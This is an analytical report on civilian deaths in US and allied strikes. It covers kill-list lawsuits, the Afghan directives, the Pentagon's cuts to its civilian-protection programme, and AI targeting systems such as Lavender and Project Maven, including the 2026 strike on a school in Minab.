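Some evidence suggests that military reporting of civilian deaths improved. For the 2025 campaign in Yemen, the Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths, while the Yemen Data Project counted at least 238, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). The Yemen Data Project's count is about 1.6 times the Pentagon's, or 1.8 times if the lower of the Pentagon's two inconsistent totals is right. In Yemen during Trump's first presidency, Airwars' count was about seven times the military's. The improvement may be partly due to the kind of strike, since one attack on a migrant detention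 centre accounted for a large share of the 2025 deaths, and an attack that size is hard to overlook.

### Two journalists in court

In March 2017 two journalists who believed they were on a list of people the US might kill asked a court to have them removed or give them a chance to contest their inclusion. The NSA had labelled one of them, Ahmad Zaidan, a member of al-Qaeda in its slides on detecting couriers. The other, Bilal Abdul Kareem, was an American who interviewed rebel fighters in Syria.

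To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In June 2018, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Zaidan v. Trump* that Zaidan lacked standing. She found that the leaked slides showed he was in a terrorism database, but that his claim to be on a kill list was speculation. Zaidan did not appeal.

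Kareem instead pointed to five strikes that he said had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. By his account, two hit his office building, and another, which he described as a Hellfire missile from a drone, destroyed his staff's vehicle while he sat in a car nearby. Collyer found it plausible that the US had targeted him. She refused to consider whether officials had abused their discretion or exceeded their legal powers, which she regarded as political questions, but she let his constitutional claims proceed.

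Kareem then asked for information that would have opened the classification to scrutiny: whether the US had targeted him and why, what process it had used, and whether it had carried out the five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and gave Collyer classified statements to read in private. She opened her 2019 opinion in *Kareem v. Haspel*, for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, by asking what right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. She dismissed the case because she saw no way to try it without risking the disclosure of state secrets.

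On appeal, Judge Patricia Millett called the government's argument an "extraordinary" proposition that would let the executive "unilaterally decide to kill U.S. citizens", FindLaw reported. But the three-judge panel never ruled on it. Henderson (2021) wrote for the court in *Kareem v. Haspel* that Kareem lacked standing too, because he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The court set aside Collyer's ruling and ordered her to dismiss the case for lack of standing instead. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in November 2021, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021).

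The appeals court had a reasonable point about the evidence. Syria, Russia and several other countries had forces in the war, and Idlib and Aleppo were major battlefields. Many reporters there who were on no country's target list must have had narrow escapes, so several near misses are weak evidence that a reporter was being targeted. The destroyed vehicle would be stronger evidence if Kareem could prove which country's drone had fired.

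But the two doctrines together make such a case almost impossible to win. To get into court, Kareem needed facts that only the government had, and if he had got in, the government could have used the privilege to withhold them. Collyer may have learned from the classified statements whether Kareem was on a list, but she had to decide only whether disclosure would be dangerous, not whether he had been classified correctly. People at risk from a signature strike are in an even weaker position, because no list contains their names and they cannot know that they might need to sue.

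### Congress

Under the 2013 guidance, agencies had to notify selected members of Congress of each new plan and each operation, and update them at least every three months on the named people the agencies had approval to kill. The published text requires no such update on unnamed targets. Members depended on what the agencies told them, and what the agencies told them about the 2018 strike in Somalia was wrong for almost a year.

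Public questions sometimes got a quicker response. In May 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether his staff had checked public allegations of almost 40 attacks on Iranian schools and hospitals. He said they had not. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking them and that only one, on a school in Minab, matched an American strike. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* points out that this contradicts what civil society groups found. Congress had prompted a review but could not ensure that it was thorough, and a weekend was very little time for so many cases.

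### The Afghan directives

The best evidence that rules can save civilians comes from the war in Afghanistan, which the 2013 guidance did not cover. In a July 2009 tactical directive, General McChrystal told commanders to limit air attacks on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could still call for such attacks in narrow circumstances, including self-defence. McChrystal's predecessor had issued a milder version in 2008.

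The table compares the United Nations mission's count of deaths with the US Air Force's count of bombs and missiles. The third row is calculated from the first two.

| Afghanistan | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by international and Afghan government air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Bombs and missiles released | about 5,050 | about 4,180 | about 5,100 |
| Civilians killed per 100 weapons | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
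| Civilians killed by all sides | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |

Aircraft released about as many weapons in 2010, the first full year under the directive, as in 2008, but killed fewer than a third as many civilians. Total civilian deaths rose as insurgents killed more people, so a quieter war doesn't explain the drop. Neither does the August 2008 attack on the village of Azizabad, which the UN found had killed about 90 civilians. Without those deaths, the 2008 rate would still be 9.1 civilian deaths per 100 weapons released.

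Other factors could account for part of the fall. The number of American troops roughly tripled between early 2009 and late 2010, so more people on the ground could see what aircraft were about to hit. Special forces also carried out many more night raids, which may have replaced some airstrikes. The rates themselves are rough, because the weapons count leaves out army helicopters, whose victims the UN did include. The directive is still a likely cause, because the largest drop followed it and it restricted the kind of attack that had killed the most civilians.

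Some soldiers complained that the limits put them in danger. American deaths rose in 2010, but there were also three times as many troops and the fighting was heavier, so we can't tell from the totals whether the directive was responsible.

McChrystal's rule may have worked because it mostly concerned places. A commander who refuses to bomb a house protects the family inside even if he is wrong about who they are. The near-certainty standard protected people only if officials classified them correctly. The Uruzgan attack fits this explanation. It happened less than eight months after the directive, but the victims were travelling in vehicles in open country, where the limits on bombing houses did not help them.

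The improvement did not last. Currier cites UN statistics showing that in 2015, after most American troops had left, US airstrikes killed civilians at the highest rate in seven years. An attack on a hospital in Kunduz that October killed 42 people, so a single error accounts for much of the rise.

### The 2022 plan

After the Kabul strike and the publication of the casualty files, the Pentagon tried to make such lessons permanent. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, released in August 2022, set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. Many addressed failures described earlier. Red teams would challenge the assumptions behind a proposed strike, other teams would map where civilians lived and worked, and assessment cells would review reports of harm. The records would be kept in a shared database, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would teach commands the lessons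 from earlier cases.

By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Center for Civilians in Conflict research cited by Just Security. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 seven objectives were "mostly complete" and four "partially complete", although its appendix lists six and five. The grading was generous, because an action could count as mostly complete if just over half of the offices responsible had finished it or were on track to. The objective on misidentification and cognitive bias was only partially complete.

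Completing the plan's actions would not have proved that it protected anyone. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended goals and measures for judging the plan's effects, but the Pentagon rejected the recommendation. So nobody can say how many deaths the plan prevented, and the harm from its loss is equally hard to measure.

### What the Pentagon cut

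Early in 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked 11 commands to choose between cutting the civilian protection programme's staff by 65 per cent, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Central Command warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

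Staff learned in March 2025 that their offices would close, according to Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a formal decision, but most of the programme was already gone. The figures below come from the inspector general, Just Security, The Intercept, Rose and Allam, and the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026).

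| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All dedicated staff | more than 160 | about 10 per cent of that |
| Center of Excellence | about 40 people | 9 people |
| Central Command's team | 10 or 16, depending on the source | 1 person |
| Shared database | due in October 2025 | Army ended funding |
| Red-team training | Army school reopened in 2023 | Army ended funding for instructors |
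| Senior steering committee | seven meetings in two years | none between December 2024 and September 2025 |
| Annual funding | $72.8 million estimated need | $11.6 million for 2026; apparently none requested for 2027 |

Rose and Allam report that US forces have killed hundreds of civilians since the cuts. The cuts may have contributed, as Central Command had predicted, but the number of attacks also rose sharply. The cuts more clearly damaged fact-finding. Central Command still had 15 incidents from Yemen to assess in August 2026, and officials told The Intercept that the cases from the war with Iran would far outnumber them.

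The law has kept part of the programme in place. Congress had required both a civilian-casualty policy and the Center of Excellence by statute, so the Pentagon could not abolish them by itself. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the Center. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department was obeying that requirement because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the statute also gives the Center specific tasks, and warned that the department might not be complying with its own policy.

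The Center still did some work in 2025. It ran a course for people who assess civilian harm, completed a classified study of the Yemen campaign and built an AI assistant that cut the time one army staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the information was right. In July 2026 officials told The Intercept (2026) that the Center still had nine people and that the department was preventing them from investigating major incidents.

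By late August the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme. The following month, a multinational group on protecting civilians in war met at NATO headquarters. The United States had helped found the group but sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose (2026) in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

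## Have newer AI targeting systems repeated these failures?

In the earlier strikes, people supplied the profile, watched the video and drew the wrong conclusion. Armed forces now use decision-support systems for parts of that work. These systems gather, rank or recommend options, while a person formally decides. The most public evidence is available for two of them. Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly scored the people of Gaza for likely membership of an armed group. Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in video and other intelligence, and US forces were using it when they hit a school in Iran in February 2026. Most of the old failures recur in these cases, but the software caused only some of them.

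### Lavender's scores

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They said that Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. The rating expressed how likely the person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

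Developers trained the system on people Israel already knew as militants, and it then searched for others with similar features. Abraham's examples of such features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing one's phone every few months and often changing address. These examples come from a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explains how to build a similar "target machine".

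If Lavender used these signs, the war would have weakened them as evidence. Suppose that in peacetime 60 per cent of militants and 10 per cent of other people moved often. Frequent moves would then multiply the odds that someone was a militant by six. Once the bombing had driven most of Gaza's population from home, nearly everyone was moving, so the multiplier would have fallen close to one. It is not publicly known whether the developers corrected for this.

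Lavender had no fixed threshold. One officer said the number of targets kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and peaked at about 37,000. Under a broad definition, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. The officers also described cases of mistaken identity, such as flagging a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. The NSA's courier detector had the same weakness because it also scored a device, and someone had to assume who was holding it.

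The officers said the army approved Lavender's lists for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. That figure is a predictive value, which the NSA never measured for SKYNET. If the staff checked 300 names, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 93 per cent, so the sample was large enough to be informative. At a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who did not belong to the group.

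A larger sample would not have fixed the check's other problems. The checkers presumably relied on the army's own intelligence, some of which may also have gone into the scores, so they had no independent evidence to compare the scores against. They also checked affiliation, which is a looser test than whether someone is a lawful target. An officer who had worked with the developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A checker with the same loose definition would have counted a rescue worker on the Hamas government's payroll as a correct result.

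A sample taken at one threshold also doesn't show how accurate the list is when the threshold moves. Suppose that 90 per cent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are militants, and that commanders then lower the threshold to add 17,000 more people, half of them militants. The proportion of listed people who are militants falls to 72 per cent, and the number wrongly listed rises from 2,000 to 10,500.

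### Twenty seconds

One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and got through dozens a day. By then he checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

Checking for a man's voice would reveal that a militant's wife was using his phone, but it would not rule out a policeman, a militant's brother or a man with the same name, so the review did not make most of the errors the officers described any less likely. This is one officer's account of his own work, and others may have taken more care. But the officers also said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone.

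The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

A week later the Guardian published details of a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by a colonel who ran data science and AI at Unit 8200. He described starting from the known members of a group, calculating features of the people around them, ranking the results and choosing a threshold. He said the unit had used the method during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture is strong evidence that Israel had software for predicting who was a militant, but it doesn't confirm what the officers said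 about how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

### How Lavender's task differed from SKYNET's

Lavender and SKYNET worked from the same basic idea: learn patterns in surveillance data on known members of a group, then search a whole population for other members.

| | SKYNET experiment | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Population searched | 55 million phones | most of 2.3 million people |
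| Looking for | couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders | members of two armed groups |
| Known examples | seven phones, plus numbers from reports | known militants, number not reported |
| Data | phone metadata | many kinds of surveillance |
| Error measure | false alarm rate of 0.18% or 0.008% when half the couriers are missed | 10% of a sample of flagged people wrong |
| Use in strikes | none documented | main source of names in the first weeks, which the army denies |

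Lavender's task was much easier than SKYNET's because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants in a small population. Its 3,700 errors would be about 0.16 per cent of the Gaza residents who belonged to neither group, which is nearly the same false alarm rate as the NSA's first random forest had. Yet with 100 couriers in Pakistan, the forest would have been right about only one in 2,000 of the people it flagged. Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy is therefore plausible, and the base-rate problem that made SKYNET useless as a kill list does not rule out Lavender. Lavender's reported use is worse, however, because a high score could lead to a bombing after 20 seconds of review, whereas the NSA's scores were leads for analysts to develop.

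These attacks were personality strikes in form, but many people were on the list because they matched a profile, as in a signature strike.

Later evidence is more about who was killed than about how accurately the classifier worked. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters would make up 17 per cent of the total. The Israeli army disputed the figures, and the database could have missed fighters whose names Israel did not know.

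The 17 per cent does not measure Lavender's accuracy either. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to bomb listed men at home, where they were easier to find, and that in the first weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Strikes carried out this way could have killed mostly people who were not on the list, even if the list had no errors.

### Project Maven and the vehicle in Barisha

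The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects such as vehicles in drone video, a more modest task than Lavender's. Google, its first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, replaced it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, separates two parts of the programme. Computer-vision models, trained on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery, detect objects. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines those detections with radar, text reports and other data on one screen and helps staff choose targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* notes that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and that people can check the labels the models assign.

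According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited in Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The first models' accuracy fell below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10 per cent, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model mostly missed vehicles or mostly detected vehicles that weren't there. It also measures only whether the model labelled the object correctly, and a model can correctly label a truck when nobody knows who is inside.

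That gap mattered in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept and Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe an attack about 300 metres from the compound. Most of the American cameras were pointing at the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack.

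A farm labourer named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. Helicopter fire killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

By this account, the software found a vehicle and a person decided it was a threat. Nothing in the account indicates that Maven labelled the passengers as fighters. But without the detection, the three men might have driven past unseen.

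Accurate software can increase civilian deaths by drawing attention to more vehicles that people may misjudge. Suppose observers notice 50 passing vehicles over many raids, wrongly judge one to be hostile, and attack it. If software brings 150 vehicles to their attention and their error rate stays the same, they will attack three innocent vehicles. The software would also reveal real attackers the troops would otherwise miss, and whether it does more good than harm depends on how well people judge what it finds.

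### Somalia before and after Maven

Manson reports that Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars had been tracking American strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, except the last row, which is calculated from the other rows.

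| Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes, minimum | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a higher death rate per strike.

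The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence. The share rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The minimum death tolls also depend on the date of the count. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, February 2020) gave Airwars' range for the whole period since 2007 as 71 to 139 deaths. Airwars' minimum for only two of those years is now 79, so the group must have added or reclassified cases since then.

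Even with perfect counts, the comparison could not show what effect Maven had, because the rules for strikes had changed a few months earlier. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the near-certainty standard there and let lower-ranking officers approve attacks. Looser rules would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, which is the pattern in the table.

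The timing of the rise fits the change in rules better than Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018, according to a news agency report carried by SpaceWar. That is just under four a month in both periods, so the pace jumped when the rules changed and stayed flat through Maven's first year in the country. It then rose to about 12 a month in January and February 2019. Maven may have contributed to this second jump, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster, but many other things may have contributed too.

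The new rules were also in force for about nine of the 24 months that Shabibi counts as "before". This makes the earlier period look more violent than it would have been under the old rules, so the comparison understates the combined effect of the rules and the software.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but the same figures can't show that it increased harm either. If looser rules alone would have raised the toll to 60 deaths per 100 strikes, Maven could have saved lives even though the rate rose to 52. Separating the two effects would require comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

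The Pentagon was testing an unproven classifier in Somalia, where errors were least likely to come to light. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Manson adds that the operational risks of making mistakes there "weren't as high". The El Buur strike also showed that the military could lose track of its own findings about civilian deaths in Somalia.

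### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026) also records at least 157 dead, and 95 wounded. Iranian officials said more than 175 children and teachers were killed.

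The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the wall between the school and the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the building had its own entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

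The military did not update its records when the building changed. A former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate possible targets years in advance, with several layers of oversight. But once a building is in the database, it might go unchecked until commanders consider a strike. In March, a US official told Turse (2026, *Pentagon Report*) that Central Command had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency.

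*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a much fuller account that Bloomberg published in September, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. A satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed and recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, and the correction never reached the people who drew up the target list seven years later. A Los Angeles Times report, relayed by The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, also describes an analyst who had spotted changes at the site.

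The casualty files from Iraq and Syria showed that the military seldom found out what its targets had really been. At Minab, someone had found out in time, but the organisation still acted on the old label. A spam filter with this fault would let people report misfiled messages but store the reports where its engineers never looked.

The target at Minab was a building that the military had classified years before, so no crew misread the behaviour of the people there. Pattern-of-life analysis might have saved the school, because anyone who watched the site on a few school mornings would probably have seen children arriving. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Turse that the imagery and intelligence a targeter first receives are "just the start". Specialists in civilian harm could have checked for signs of a school, but none reviewed the site, and staff cuts had left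 Central Command with only one such specialist.

### Maven's part in the strike

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier wars took minutes with Maven.

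The sources said some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much and expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. When Maven did not flag the school, they took that as reassurance. The West Point experiment did not test for this mistake.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are badly out of date, and staff believe the software catches nine in ten such errors. When no warning appears, they will conclude that only about two bad entries remain. But if the software never checked for old data, all 20 remain, and the lack of a warning is not evidence of accuracy because none would have appeared either way.

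Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Erfan goes too far in treating this as a tacit admission, because a company can add a safeguard after an accident without having promised one before. The change does show that such a check was feasible within months. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told Central Command's staff that Maven lacked this check, and much of the responsibility depends on that.

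In July, however, CNN reported from a different set of leaks that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Its three sources said that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from the one that produced the recommendations, or if they were general alerts that did not single out Minab. But the accounts imply different remedies, depending on whether people overrode a working safeguard or relied on one that did not exist.

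Time pressure alone is a poor excuse for leaving old entries unchecked. Assuming ten minutes each, comparing 1,000 targets with recent satellite images would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would need far longer, but a school with a painted playground visible in commercial images should have been easy to check.

### Was AI to blame?

Reports differed from the start on whether AI was at fault for the school strike in Iran. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said people had made the mistake. The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. Accounts also differ about the role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which worked with Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested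 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times wrote that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Louis Mosley of Palantir said of the system in general that "there's always a human in the loop", in an interview quoted by MyJoyOnline. Bloomberg's account is consistent with both statements, since it does not describe Maven as ordering or launching the attack. But human involvement does not ensure careful review, since the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each name was also in the loop.

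*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) makes the opposing case and compares Minab with the attacks on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on Zemerai Ahmadi's car in Kabul in 2021. An even closer precedent is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when American databases still listed the embassy at its former address. Armed forces could therefore make this error before they had any AI.

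The evidence supports most of that argument. The false label was older than Maven's role in the war, and a paper list with the same entry could have led to the same strike. But the software reportedly sped up the work. When staff needed hours to build a list, somebody had to handle each entry and might have asked when anyone had last checked it. Software that does the same work in minutes removes that chance unless its designers or users add a check. The Pentagon can still be blamed, because it decided how to use Maven and how many targets to hit in a day.

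### The unreleased inquiry

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, according to Bloomberg's sources. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that he said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." By then, the military had still not formally admitted causing the deaths, though it had said the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base.

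The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's reporting that the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week and found that the strike was probably American. The Defense Intelligence Agency generally conducts the third stage, a full review of all the intelligence. This review almost always follows a strike this prominent, but as of early July nobody had ordered it. One source said it could not run alongside the independent investigation, which a general from outside Central Command was leading. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment contradicted Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear programme.

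The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. The command let only a few officers see the interviews with service members, even though commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used them. An official said the delay was because the mistakes went back years and needed more examination. That may be true, but anyone choosing targets from the same database in the meantime needed to know that its entries could be badly out of date.

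The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object. The United States says it never intentionally targets civilians, and an honest mistake about what a building is would normally count against such a finding. The warnings that CNN described therefore also matter legally, because officials who ignored repeated notices that their data was old have a weaker claim to an honest mistake.

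In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a recurrence. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly complete for months, but that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had announced no date as of 23 October. The department has moved faster to expand the software's use. Earlier in 2026 the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a status that secures its place across the armed forces.

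## Could better algorithms and better procedures avoid these errors?

People made most of the mistakes described so far, and software might have caught some of them. Larry Lewis, who had compared drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan, made a detailed case for this with his CNA colleague Ilachinski in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), drawing on about 2,000 incidents. In about half of the incidents, troops had mistaken civilians for the target, although US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed several tools, listed here with the errors each might catch.

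| Proposed tool | What it would do | Error it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by alert | Watch the area around a target while the crew zooms in | Someone walking into the target area |
| Change alert | Compare the images used for planning with the latest ones | A military building that has become a school |
| Swap alert | Check that the vehicle on the screen is still the original one | A crew following the wrong car after losing sight of the right one |
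| Symbol recognition | Look for a red cross or red crescent | A hospital whose markings the crew missed |
| Civilian pattern of life | Map where civilians and aid groups live and work | An aid worker whose errands look suspicious |

The Australian armed forces had already tested symbol recognition in the field. The other tools were proposals, though similar techniques were in use for other purposes.

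Lewis and Ilachinski asked whether such tools could have prevented the 2021 strike on Zemerai Ahmadi's car in Kabul. He reportedly stopped that day at the aid organisation where he worked. The military counts visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence against a driver, but it had no similar process for counting visits that suggest he is harmless. By the odds rule, a stop that is 20 times as likely for an aid worker as for a bomber should divide the odds that the driver is a bomber by 20. An alert might also have drawn attention to the children before the launch. However, Margulies (2023) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the Air Force's inspector general partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video, and software would have had to use the same video.

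An alarm doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose crews have missed nearby civilians in 20 of 1,000 planned strikes. Software detects the civilians in 14 of those cases and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 980, or 49. Only 14 of its 63 alerts are right, a predictive value of 22 per cent. That would be disastrous for a list of people to kill, but here a false alarm usually only delays the strike while somebody looks again. The main danger is that crews get used to false alarms and start ignoring them.

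Software also doesn't get tired, and RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) suggests that models trained on a very wide range of material might detect risks to civilians that people overlook.

A model's errors are also easier to measure than a drone crew's. A programmer can add snow to thousands of old images and count how many more mistakes the model makes.

### Published tests of machines and people

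The few published results do not favour the algorithms. The Maven figures given earlier, 60 per cent correct against 84 per cent for human analysts, come from early tests on recognising tanks, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In a still earlier combat trial, a Maven algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy after a week, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Both results can be right because the objects and conditions differed. They are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved quickly since, so they don't show what the best systems can do now.

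Even the weaker software could have helped the analysts miss fewer tanks. If they missed 16 per cent and the software missed 40 per cent, and their misses were independent, both would have missed only 6.4 per cent. But anyone who accepted a detection from either source would also have accepted the false alarms of both, and the published figures do not include false alarms. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer targets is a good trade when searching for hidden children, but it may be a very bad one when searching for people to attack.

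### More targets, less time

The most common objection is about speed. Just Security reports that the 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war with Iran were ten times as many as US forces could process before Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

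Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day. They can spend 48 minutes on each target if there are 100 a day, but less than five minutes if there are 1,000.

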